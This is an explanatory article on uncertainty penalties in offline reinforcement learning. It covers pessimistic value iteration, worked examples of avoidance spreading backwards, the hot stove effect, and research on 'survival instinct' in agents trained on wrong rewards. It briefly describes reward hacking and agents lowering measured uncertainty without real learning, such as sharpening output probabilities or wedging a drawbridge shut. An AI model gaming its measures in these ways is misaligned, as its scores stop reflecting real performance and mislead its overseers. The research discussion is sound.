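# Agents that seek states where their own value estimates are confident

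## What does it mean to penalise an agent for its own uncertainty?

An uncertainty penalty is an amount that designers subtract from a learning agent's reward, or from its estimate of future reward, in proportion to how unsure the agent is about it. The penalty is meant to stop the agent from acting on mistakes in what it has learned. Researchers use such penalties mostly in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to make a series of decisions, and more recently in training language models. As a side effect, the penalty gives the agent a reason to stay where its estimates are confident, whether or not anything good happens there.

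### Rewards, policies and value estimates

A robot that delivers parcels in a town is always in some *state*, such as being at a particular street corner with a certain battery level and number of parcels on board. It picks an *action*, such as turning left, which leads to a next state and sometimes earns a *reward*, say one point per parcel delivered. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Designers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives an example with a factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15 = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent prefers the shorter route.

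The robot cannot observe its future rewards, so it learns a *value estimate*, which is a guess at their discounted total from a given state, or from a given action in that state. If these estimates are good, the robot can act well by taking the action with the highest one. Most methods learn them by *bootstrapping*, which means setting the value of this corner to the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate of the next corner, which is also a guess.

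In *offline reinforcement learning*, the robot cannot learn by driving around, as it ordinarily would, and must find the best policy it can from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as the logs of human couriers. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as a case where this may be the only option. Hospitals would not let a half-trained policy treat patients, but they hold long records of past treatment. The states and actions that occur in the records are the *data support*. To do better than the couriers, the robot has to do something they did not do, so it has to predict what would happen on streets that the logs barely cover.

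Sometimes the reward is also a learned estimate. No one can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgements of a language model's outputs and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the language model scores highly without doing what the score was meant to measure.

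### Why a maximiser finds its own mistakes

Suppose ten routes are equally good, and the robot's estimate for each is right on average but off by some random error. The robot takes the route with the highest estimate, which is the one with the luckiest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the winning estimate overshoots the truth by about one and a half standard deviations. In general, for estimates X_a of the actions a,

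E[max X_a] ≥ max E[X_a].

This is the optimizer's curse, or winner's curse. Murphy gives a small example in which an agent can stop at once for a reward of 0, or move to a second state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Stopping has the higher expected reward, but the learner may still move to the second state because some of the many noisy actions there are bound to look better.

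A model that passes the usual tests is still subject to this problem. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated matching refugees to cities in a setting where no matching could beat random assignment on employment. They then applied a published method that fits a predictive model, optimises the matching against it and uses predictions of the same kind to estimate the gain. The method estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. The simulation involved a single round of assignments rather than a learning agent, but the mechanism carries over because it requires only imperfect estimates and a procedure that picks the highest.

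The problem gets worse over a series of decisions. Bista (2026) explains in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that errors bootstrap into further errors, so an inflated estimate for one corner raises the estimates for the corners that lead to it. In offline learning, the update also takes a maximum over all possible next actions, including actions that appear nowhere in the data. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) describes the result as gross overestimation and policies that exploit nonexistent value. A robot that learns by driving would enter the promising alley, find it blocked and lower its estimate, but an offline robot would not discover the blockage until after deployment.

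### The penalty

The remedy is to mark down whatever the agent knows little about:

score = estimate − λ × uncertainty.

The weight λ (other papers write α or β) sets how much each unit of uncertainty lowers the score. Suppose the logs contain 400 rides along the high street, with an estimated value of 0.80, and 4 rides through the alley, with an estimated value of 0.90. If uncertainty is one over the square root of the number of rides, it is 0.05 for the high street and 0.5 for the alley. With λ = 0.5, the high street scores 0.775 and the alley 0.65, so the robot takes the high street. It would take the alley if λ were below about 0.22.

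The term "uncertainty-penalized reward" comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment from recorded data, lets the policy practise inside that model, and replaces each reward r with r − λu, where u estimates how wrong the model's prediction of the *next state* may be. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The gap between a policy's return in the model and its return in the real environment is a discounted sum, along the policy's path, of the differences in value between where the model predicts it will land and where it would really land.
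2. Each difference is at most some constant c times the distance between the predicted and the real distribution of next states.
3. If u is never smaller than that distance, subtracting λu at every step (with λ equal to c times the discount factor) more than covers the gap.

The penalised return is then a lower bound on the real return, so it is safe to maximise. This guarantee depends on the condition in step 3. Yu and colleagues prove their result for a u that bounds the error, but their experiments use a heuristic u that is not guaranteed to do so. Other work has nonetheless adopted the scheme. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, adapts it to train policies for real robots.

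Other methods leave the reward unchanged and lower the value estimate. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the mean of several value networks' estimates and subtracts β times their standard deviation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a penalty term in the learning update that lowers the estimates where data are scarce. Choosing actions by a low or worst-case estimate is called *pessimism*.

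Designers usually reward uncertainty, rather than penalise it, in agents that can still experiment. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts the two settings. Online, a bonus for uncertainty leads the agent to visit unfamiliar places and learn about them. Offline, the agent can't learn any more by exploring, so the bonus becomes a penalty. This penalty makes the agent avoid regions with little data even when they are good. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the penalty's weight needs careful tuning, and that a penalty may hold back exploration if the agent later goes online.

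### Measuring uncertainty

The argument for a penalty concerns only one of two kinds of uncertainty, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) illustrates with a die. Not knowing how many sides the die has is *epistemic uncertainty*, a lack of information that looking at the die would fix. Not knowing which side will come up is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is due to chance and can't be reduced by looking. In reinforcement learning, chance enters through random rewards, random transitions between states and the policy's own randomness (*Stochastic Actor-Critic*, 2026). If the robot's town has a drawbridge, more rides will reveal how often the bridge is up, but not whether it will be up at noon tomorrow.

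No instrument reads off epistemic uncertainty directly, and designers rely on three stand-ins.

One way to measure uncertainty is to use visit counts. If the data contain an action in a state n times, the uncertainty is set to c/√n for some constant c, so halving it takes four times the data. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this works when all the states can be listed, but that nobody knows how best to extend it to large domains. An agent working from camera images, for example, may never see the same state twice.

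One way to measure an agent's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different random starting points and take the variance of their estimates. Training brings the estimates closer together where there are data. Elsewhere, they still depend on the starting points and tend to differ.

Random network distillation uses prediction error to measure novelty. A second network learns to copy the outputs of a frozen network with random weights, using the recorded data. The copy is good on familiar inputs and poor on unfamiliar ones, so a larger error signals a more novel input. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that the squared error is equivalent to the variance of an ensemble when the networks are infinitely wide. For networks of practical size, this equivalence is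 an idealisation.

A penalty based on an ensemble's variance can include chance as well as disagreement between the networks. When each network forecasts a spread of outcomes, the total variance is the average of the forecast variances (chance) plus the variance of the networks' mean forecasts (disagreement). *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted this kind of penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both. If the penalty is purely epistemic, a robot loses its reluctance to cross the drawbridge once the data contain enough crossings, but if the penalty blends the two, part of that reluctance is permanent.

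### Four things an agent can be unsure of

Papers that speak of "uncertainty" may mean quite different quantities:

- **The reward.** How many points will this earn? *EUBRL* (2025) defines it as the variance, across the hypotheses the agent still considers possible, of the expected reward, and gives a separate formula of the same form for the next state. With human judgements there is a further complication, because people disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore measures the spread among human annotators separately from the spread among its value networks.
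- **The next state.** Where will this action lead? This is the quantity in MOPO.
- **Long-run value.** How well will things go from here on, under this policy?
- **The model's own output.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the probabilities are spread thinly, it is in one sense unsure of its answer, though it may only have several good phrasings to choose from.

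An agent can easily be certain about the next state but uncertain about long-run value. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a chain of states in which the recorded agent always took action *a*, while the policy being evaluated takes the untried action *b* at the third state. The data fully cover the first two states, so the agent knows exactly where each step there leads. The value of those states is still uncertain because the policy goes on to take an action that isn't in the data. A penalty on next-state uncertainty would not affect those early steps unless planning carried the later penalty back to them.

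The model's output probabilities differ from the other three because they are part of its own behaviour, and training can change them directly. The other three are facts about the world or about people's judgements, and the agent's estimates of them can be right or wrong.

### Where the preference comes from

The ordinary objective of reinforcement learning, maximising expected reward, does not penalise uncertainty. An agent that is unsure of the reward averages over the possibilities, and only the average counts. Murphy illustrates such beliefs with two slot machines whose chances of paying out are unknown. For one machine, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely; for the other, values near one half are more likely. Both beliefs average 0.5, so an agent maximising expected reward is indifferent between the machines for a single pull. If many pulls remain, it should try the less familiar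 machine first, since there is more to learn from it. If we subtract one standard deviation from each average, the scores fall to 0.21 for the less familiar machine and 0.28 for the other, so the agent prefers the more familiar machine solely because of the penalty.

A plain maximiser may still give up some reward for information, such as a map, that leads to better choices, but not for certainty that changes none of its choices. A perfect maximiser would not need the penalty. It would average over all the possibilities, starting from the right beliefs, which already discounts estimates that are high by luck and so removes the winner's curse. Designers add a penalty as a rough substitute for this correction, because real networks produce single fitted guesses without it.

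### Three ways to lower a penalty

Once uncertainty costs points, an agent can save points in three ways.

The agent can **avoid the uncertain state**, as designers intend. The robot, for example, keeps to the high street. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe what happens as the weight on the penalty grows. In the limit, the reward stops mattering and the agent follows a "minimal uncertainty policy", which can keep the agent in states that appear often in the data.

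The agent can **make the state certain**. If it is still learning, it can gather data until it knows the alley as well as the high street, provided it plans far enough ahead to accept the penalties along the way. It can also change the world to make outcomes more predictable. For example, a robot can wedge the drawbridge shut so that every later crossing is predictable, which lowers its penalty if the penalty covers randomness in outcomes.

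Or it can **lower the measured uncertainty** without lowering the uncertainty itself. A language model penalised for unsure answers can sharpen its output probabilities without learning anything new. Several networks trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer, which makes the ensemble's measured uncertainty too low. The winner's curse applies here too, because an agent that minimises measured uncertainty tends to favour states where the measure is too low. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find no penalty weight that fixes a bad measure. With a high weight, the agent goes to states the measure wrongly marks as safe, and with a low weight, it goes back to exploiting errors in the estimated reward.

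## How does the penalty turn into a preference for familiar states?

An uncertainty penalty can make an agent avoid an unfamiliar state even if everything it has seen there was good, and the agent starts steering away several steps before it would arrive. Both effects occur because the agent computes each value estimate from later ones. This uncertainty is epistemic and concerns rewards and next states.

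### Pessimistic value iteration

The clearest version of the mechanism comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Their offline algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), handles tasks of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It works backwards from the last step, because the value of a state depends on what comes after it. At each step h it does the following:

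1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. This sum is the *Bellman backup*. After the final step, all values are zero.
2. Compute Γ, a bound on how far off that estimate may be.
3. Subtract Γ from the estimate.
4. Clip the result to the possible range, which runs from 0 to the number of steps left.
5. In each state, pick the action with the highest result, record that result as the state's value, and go back one step.

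Line 1 uses the value recorded in line 5 when it computes the backup for the previous step, so a penalty subtracted late in the task also affects the values of earlier states.

The algorithm comes with a guarantee if Γ really does bound the error for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. The estimate is then off by at most Γ, and the algorithm subtracts another Γ, so the result falls short of the true backup by somewhere between 0 and 2Γ and never exceeds it. Jin and colleagues prove that the policy's total shortfall, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

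2 × (the expected sum of Γ along the best policy's path).

The bound depends only on the data along the best path. A bad option that looks good because of three lucky records can't mislead the agent. But if the best path runs through states with little data, the bound is loose and the agent may settle for something worse. For linear problems, a well-studied class, Jin and colleagues show that no other method could do much better from the same data in the worst case. So an agent that can't collect more data has good reason to be cautious.

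When the states can be listed, Γ can be the penalty c/√n, where n is the visit count. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) uses a c of the order of H. The penalty contains a square root because the typical error of an average over n samples shrinks as 1/√n.

### Two rooms

Suppose an agent can settle in one of two rooms. The data contain 100 visits to a familiar room, with an average reward of 0.5 per step, and 4 visits to a new room, with an average reward of 0.8. The penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, and the discount factor is 0.9. A separate corridor leads to each room, and each corridor has no reward and 100 visits in the data.

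| | Familiar room | New room |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay per step | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Visits in the data | 100 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pay after the penalty | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Value of staying for good | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Value of the corridor leading there | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Value of that corridor with no penalties | 4.5 | 7.2 |

The agent chooses the familiar room even though it estimates a higher value for the new one. If we multiply the penalty by a coefficient c, the two rooms tie when 0.5 − 0.1c = 0.8 − 0.5c, which gives c = 0.75. The agent moves to the new room when c is below 0.75 and stays in the familiar one when c is above it.

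A coefficient of 1 is small compared with the theoretical one. The theoretical penalty grows with the horizon because a mistake about the next state can lose the agent all its future reward. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps. With c = 10, the penalties would be 1 and 5, larger than the reward in either room, and clipping would set both values to 0. The familiar room would need more than 400 visits before its value rose above 0. Designers usually tune the coefficient instead of using the theoretical one.

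### How avoidance spreads backwards

The value of staying in a room for good is its penalised pay divided by 1 − 0.9, hence 4.0 and 3.0. A corridor is worth its own penalty plus the discounted value of the room behind it:

- familiar side: −0.1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.5
- new side: −0.1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.6

Both corridors are equally familiar to the agent, but it still avoids the one that leads to the new room. The penalties lower that corridor's value by 4.6 points. Only 0.1 of this comes from uncertainty about the corridor itself. The other 4.5 comes from the new room's penalty, which the backup propagates to the corridor. The corridor's visit count alone therefore doesn't explain why the agent avoids it.

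A longer corridor weakens this preference but doesn't reverse it. Each extra step multiplies the gap between the two sides by 0.9, so an agent ten steps from the rooms still prefers the familiar side by 0.35 points. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) works out this discounted version of PEVI. In its bound, the uncertainty of a state t steps ahead has weight 0.9^t when the discount factor is 0.9.

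Avoidance spreads back through earlier states only until it reaches one where the agent could choose a well-known alternative. If a hall has a door to each room, the hall is worth 3.5, because the backup uses the value of the *best* next action. It would still be worth 3.5 if the new room were ten times as uncertain. The agent's value estimate assumes it will choose the familiar door later, so it has no reason to avoid the hall now.

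A model of human anxiety drops exactly this assumption. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, a review, describe an agent that values the next state as a mixture of its best and its worst action:

V(s) = (1 − β) × max Q(s, a) + β × min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the value estimate for action a in state s, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. Take a staircase where holding the rail leads to an outcome worth 10 and a careless step leads to one worth −10. With β = 0 the top of the stairs is worth 10, because the agent will hold the rail. With β = 0.25 it is worth 5, and with β = 0.5 it is worth 0. The low value then spreads to the landing, the hallway and whatever comes before them. As Mahajan and Seymour explain, a single pessimistic belief, that one will fail to avoid the danger later, can account for exaggerated threat, for fear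 that generalises to distant situations and for persistent avoidance.

The anxious agent in this model knows what the rail does and need not lack data about anything, but it doubts its own later choices. An agent with an uncertainty penalty instead trusts its later choices and doubts its data. Avoidance spreads backward in the same way in both agents, but the anxious agent's avoidance continues through forks where the penalised agent's would stop.

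Some planners favour predictable paths, whether or not those paths are familiar. Vanhée and de Graaf (2026), in *Markovian Models Anxious to Stay on the Beaten Path*, penalise a planner for the entropy of its future path, which rises with the number of paths the planner might follow and with how evenly the probability is spread over them. Their planner knows all the probabilities from the start, so more visits would not lower the penalty. Because the penalty accumulates at every step while the path remains uncertain, the planner also tends to resolve a gamble early.

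### Adding up penalties is not the same as measuring long-run uncertainty

PEVI subtracts a penalty at every step, so a route's total penalty is the sum of its one-step penalties. This sum is often larger than the agent's uncertainty about the route's total value, because errors at different steps partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total error is smaller than the sum of the one-step standard deviations that 1/√n measures.

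O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, turn this into a method. They define uncertainty as the variance of a policy's long-run value, given the data so far, and compute a bound u on it with a recursion that looks like an ordinary backup:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + average of u(s′, a′) over the next states and actions.

Here ν is the local uncertainty about the reward and the next state. The value u is provably never smaller than the true variance, assuming the agent cannot visit the same state twice in one episode. The agent takes the square root only after computing the total.

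O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads to a chain of H smaller ones. The totals are equally uncertain, but summing standard deviations along the chain overstates its uncertainty by a factor of √H. They were studying exploration, where designers *add* uncertainty as a bonus. In their simulation, a chain of 10 steps was the worse choice, and the agent with summed bonuses took much longer to stop choosing it than the agent with the uncertainty Bellman equation. When designers subtract uncertainty as a penalty instead, the same overstatement makes the chain look worse than it is.

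It can change which route an agent takes. Say a short route ends in a single payment with an expected value of 1.0, and a long route brings four small payments worth 1.2 in all. The data leave the total of each route uncertain by a standard deviation of 0.5. For the long route this means 0.25 per payment, since four independent errors of 0.25 combine to 0.5. Ignoring discounting:

- With summed one-step penalties, the short route scores 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the long route 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2. The agent takes the short route.
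- With a penalty on long-run uncertainty, the short route again scores 0.5 and the long route 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The agent takes the long route.

An agent that sums its penalties is biased against plans with many slightly uncertain steps. If all routes have the same number of independent, equally uncertain steps, summing has the same effect as a larger penalty coefficient, and a designer can correct for it by lowering the coefficient. If the routes differ in length, no single coefficient corrects the bias for all of them.

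Summing the penalties is right for the two rooms, because the new room gives the same unknown reward at every step. If the estimate of 0.8 is too high by 0.3 at one step, it is too high by 0.3 at every step, so the errors don't cancel. The uncertainty about staying for good is therefore ten times the uncertainty about one step, or 5.0, which equals the summed penalties. Treating each step's reward as a separate unknown would shrink that figure to about 1.15 and the familiar room's from 1.0 to about 0.23. The new room would then score higher, 6.85 to 4.77, on the basis of only four visits. The no-revisiting assumption rules out staying in one room like this. Making a separate copy of the room for every step formally satisfies the assumption, but the agent becomes far too confident if it treats the copies as independent.

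The penalty can also count the same uncertainty twice. Deng and colleagues train an ensemble of value networks and, in every backup, subtract the standard deviation of their estimates. Because the networks estimate long-run value, their disagreement about a corridor already includes their disagreement about the room behind it. If their estimates for a final room have a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty has a weight of 1, the corridor loses 0.9 through the room's lowered value and another 0.9 through its own penalty.

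Zanger and colleagues also list open problems with the recursive approach. The bounds may be very loose, and neural network approximations of them can fall below the true uncertainty. Which of these errors matters in practice depends on the task, and it is usually hard to tell in advance how strongly the errors at different steps are correlated.

### When avoidance keeps itself going

In offline learning the visit counts never change, so the new room has 4 visits both before and after training. The agent may be wrong to avoid the room, but avoiding it does not make the data worse, and the designer can change the coefficient and train again.

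If an agent keeps learning while it acts, its preference for a familiar state can grow stronger without any new evidence about the state it avoids. Suppose the two-room agent continues from the same scores. After 300 more steps in the familiar room, the count there is 400, the penalty has dropped to 0.05 and the score has risen to 0.45. The new room still has 4 visits and a score of 0.3. At the outset, three more visits to the new room would have reversed the choice if the rewards there had stayed as high, because with 7 visits its score would be 0.42, against 0.40 for the familiar room. But an agent that always takes the highest score never makes those three visits. If the new room really does give a reward of 0.8 per step, the agent permanently loses 0.3 per step. Only an agent that plans for its own learning would accept the few low-scoring steps needed to switch rooms.

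Researchers who study human learning call this trap the *hot stove effect*, a term from Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. It is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat on any stove lid, even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and stop learning about the options they drop. They therefore discover when they have overrated an option, because they keep trying it, but not when they have underrated one. Denrell and March argue that this creates a bias against risky and novel alternatives, which observers easily mistake for a dislike of risk. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* explains that, of two options with the same average, the riskier one more often produces a very bad result early on. One such result is enough to end the sampling, so even a risk-neutral decision maker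 ends up avoiding risk.

Unlike the cat, the agent in the two rooms never had a bad experience. Its four visits to the new room went better than its hundred visits to the familiar one. A penalty can start the same cycle of avoidance just because the agent has little data.

Experiments on people suggest that the cycle does occur, but only under some conditions. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had about 600 people draw balls from two bags with identical contents. A rigged opening phase led them to believe that the bags differed, and they then made 84 free choices. In one experiment people could gain money and in the other they could lose it. In each, the better outcome was common for half of the participants and rare for the rest. The false belief persisted only among people trying to avoid rare losses, who at the end still estimated a difference of 7 percentage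 points between the bags on average. In the other three groups, the belief had faded until the researchers could not distinguish it from zero.

In people, too, missing information only partly explains why they are slow to switch to an improving option. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports an experiment in which participants were slow to switch even when they could see what the improving option would have paid. With that information, they chose the better option 52% of the time when it was the improving one and 64% of the time when the change ran the other way. Without it, the figures were 44% and 67%. The wider gap without the information fits a hot stove effect added to some other source of inertia.

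*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that simple pessimistic learning algorithms can permanently abandon the better of two options. In its model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two products using all earlier reviews, which is equivalent to a single learner choosing repeatedly between two actions. A pessimistic customer scores each product by its average rating minus √(η/n), where n is the product's number of reviews and η sets the degree of pessimism. With η = 1, this is the penalty from the two rooms. Suppose each product starts with N reviews, enough to keep the penalties moderate, and the products are too close in quality for the reviews to settle which is better. Then, with probability at least on the order of 1/√N, nobody ever tries the better product again. The result holds for any degree of pessimism, even if it varies among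 customers, and the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of customers.

Banihashem and colleagues obtain the same bound for customers who have no pessimism and pick the product with the highest average. In their setting, then, the trap comes from always taking the highest score rather than from the penalty, and pessimism does not help customers escape it. A minority of optimists does help. They score products by the average *plus* the uncertainty term, so they keep trying the neglected product, and everyone else reads their reviews. The remaining loss falls exponentially as the optimists' η increases.

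Neural-network agents that learn by acting show a related problem. In *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used algorithms, SAC and TD3, which train two value networks and use the lower of the two estimates. The lower of two numbers equals their mean minus their standard deviation, so this method penalizes uncertainty about long-run value with a weight of 1. The policy moves towards the peak of this pessimistic estimate and narrows around it. If the peak is an error, the agent can discover this only by trying actions some distance away, which it has become unlikely to do. Ciosek and colleagues call this *pessimistic underexploration* and report observing it in a simulated four-legged robot.

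Their remedy stops the low estimate from determining which data the agent collects. The agent explores with a separate policy, kept within a fixed distance of its main policy, that favours actions with a high estimate (the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation). It still trains the main policy on the low estimate to guard against overestimates. On a simulated humanoid, the hardest task they tried this on, the agent learned from fewer interactions than the best earlier methods.

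## Do trained agents really stay where they are confident?

Some trained agents do, even when their reward gives them no reason to. The best evidence comes from agents that researchers deliberately trained on the wrong reward. If an agent has nothing useful to maximise and still keeps to the states and actions in its data, pessimism is the likely cause. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 offline agents to compare right and wrong rewards. They call the tendency to stay within the data support a *survival instinct*. The uncertainty is epistemic because the agent lacks data on where unrecorded actions lead and what they are worth in the long run.

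### Hopping on the wrong reward

Li and colleagues' main example is the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as it can without falling. At each step, its true reward is one point for being upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. They took recordings of the hopper from D4RL, a standard collection of data for offline learning, and made three copies with altered rewards. They set every reward to zero in the first copy, replaced each reward with a random number between 0 and 1 in the second, and flipped the sign of the true reward in the third, so that the hopper lost points for staying upright and moving forward.

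They trained five algorithms on each copy. ATAC and PSPI train the policy against a second network that gives it the lowest value estimate roughly consistent with the data. Both are provably pessimistic. CQL lowers the value estimates of actions that are missing from the data. IQL has no explicit pessimism, but keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. Decision Transformer is not based on pessimism at all, and learns to predict the next action in recordings that earned a given total reward.

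The table gives scores on recordings from a partly trained hopper, on a scale from 0 for random actions to 100 for an expert. The recordings average 44.3, and an agent that only imitates them scores 53.3.

| | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 87.2 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
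| CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Decision Transformer | 62.4 | – | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

The choice of reward hardly matters for ATAC and PSPI. Agents trained with either method on wrong rewards all score far above the recordings they learned from, and they also stay upright longer. The recorded hopper falls after 457 steps on average, while ATAC with any of the wrong rewards lasts almost the full 1,000.

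The result is less striking than it looks, partly because Li and colleagues removed falls from the wrong-reward data. The algorithms treat a final state as one that lasts forever, so an agent could otherwise stay "within the data" by lying on the ground. The fair comparison is therefore with the second column, where falls are also removed from the true-reward data. This matters most on recordings of a hopper acting at random. On those, ATAC scores 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward. With the falls removed, the true reward gives 18.8, so most of the gap comes from the missing falls.

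Li and colleagues also used the true reward to tune how pessimistic the agents were. For each data set and each reward, they tried up to four degrees of pessimism and kept the one with the best *true* score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting, without giving them the true reward.

A flat row in the table can also have causes other than pessimism. Decision Transformer's scores vary as little with the reward as ATAC's, probably because it does not explicitly maximise reward. CQL's score does drop on the walker, a two-legged robot, but the wrong reward is not to blame. The score falls from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with the zero reward, but it also falls to 2.1 with the true reward once the falls are removed. Li and colleagues suspect that learning becomes unstable when no recording has a marked end.

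### The lava grid

A small grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. An agent starts in a corner of a five-by-five grid and has 20 steps to reach a key. It earns 1 point for the key, loses 1 for touching lava and loses 0.01 for every other move. In 100 of the 500 recordings in the data, the agent walks straight to the key and stays there until time runs out. In the other 400, it walks into the lava, which immediately ends the recording.

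An agent that imitates the most common action walks into the lava and scores −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic algorithm that works backwards from the last step, scores 0.92, the best possible result, with each of the true, zero, random and negated rewards.

The zero reward shows why. PEVI keeps a separate value for each state at each step. If a state has no data at that step, Li and colleagues set its value slightly below the lowest total the agent could earn. Here that default is −1, ignoring the count penalty. The lava recordings end early, so the agent has no data on what follows and assigns it −1. The key recordings run to the end and are worth 0. The agent therefore goes to the key, although nothing in its data indicates that keys are good or lava is bad. With the negated reward, touching lava earns a point, but a low enough default value cancels it.

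The agent avoids the lava because of the penalty for having no data at all, which is the extreme case of an uncertainty penalty. It would avoid a harmless square just as strongly if the recordings did not cover it. The 1/√n penalty plays no part here, since the grid has no randomness, and Li and colleagues note that they did not need that term.

### The theorem

Li and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An offline algorithm that is pessimistic enough behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem:

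maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

Here π is the policy and V_r(π) is its expected discounted total of r, the reward in the data, even if r is the wrong reward. The cost c is 1 for state-action pairs missing from the data and 0 otherwise, so V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data. The agent maximises the reward it was given among policies that never leave the data support.

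The argument goes as follows:

1. The data fix the reward only inside the support. Outside it, any reward is consistent with what the agent has seen.
2. Li and colleagues call an algorithm *admissible* if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered alternative under every such reward, including rewards as low as −R outside the data. The more pessimistic the algorithm, the larger R can be.
3. One of those rewards is r − λc, with a large λ. It equals r inside the data and charges λ for every step outside.
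4. A policy that does nearly as well as possible under r − λc can spend hardly any time outside, because every step there costs so much.

The reward r − λc has the same form as the uncertainty penalties in the earlier sections, but with a very crude measure of uncertainty that is zero inside the data and one outside. None of the five algorithms in the experiments subtracts a measured uncertainty from the reward, but the theorem also covers algorithms that do. One of these, MOPO, penalises uncertainty about the next state. Li and colleagues consider a variant that also learns the reward, and their result requires a penalty about as large as the greatest possible total reward wherever data are missing. The theorem doesn't cover the milder penalties that designers usually choose, and with those an agent may well leave the data if the estimated reward elsewhere is high enough.

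The pessimism parameter R has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/δ to hold the discounted time outside the data to about δ. The bound also contains a term for the extra reward the agent could collect by briefly leaving the data, so the guarantee is weaker when that reward is large.

The constraint covers the whole future, not just the next action. In the lava grid, the steps towards the lava are the most common ones in the data, so an agent that only checked whether its next action was familiar would take them. The pessimistic agent avoids them because they lead to a place where the recordings end. Avoidance spreads backward as in the previous section, but here the penalty is all-or-nothing.

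The theorem assumes that some policy can stay inside the data forever and that the algorithm can find it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not account for how hard finding that policy may be for a neural network.

### Why the result is only as good as the data

Staying within the data keeps the hopper upright because of how people collected the data. Li and colleagues say that data have a *positive bias* when every policy that solves the constrained problem, even with a wrong reward, also does well on the true reward. If the worst such policy falls short of the best possible one by ε, they call the data 1/ε-positively biased.

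One source of positive bias is the skill of whoever produced the recordings. If an expert produced them all, an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. On expert recordings of the walker and of the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, all five algorithms reach roughly expert level even when trained with wrong rewards.

The length of the recordings is another source of bias. A recording ends when the hopper falls, so the long recordings are the good ones. In the data from the partly trained hopper, the score is almost proportional to the length. The same bias arises when a person cuts a recording short to prevent an accident. An agent that seeks to stay in the data indefinitely has to copy the long recordings, in which the robot hops forward, so it ends up going forward even when it is rewarded for standing still or going backward.

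The half-cheetah cannot fall, and each of its recordings lasts 1,000 steps. On a mixture of mediocre and expert recordings, ATAC scores 91.5 with the true reward and between 41.0 and 46.4 with the wrong ones, while simple imitation scores 67.9. The agents may well be staying within the data here too, but mediocre running is as much a part of the data as expert running, and the wrong rewards don't favour expert running.

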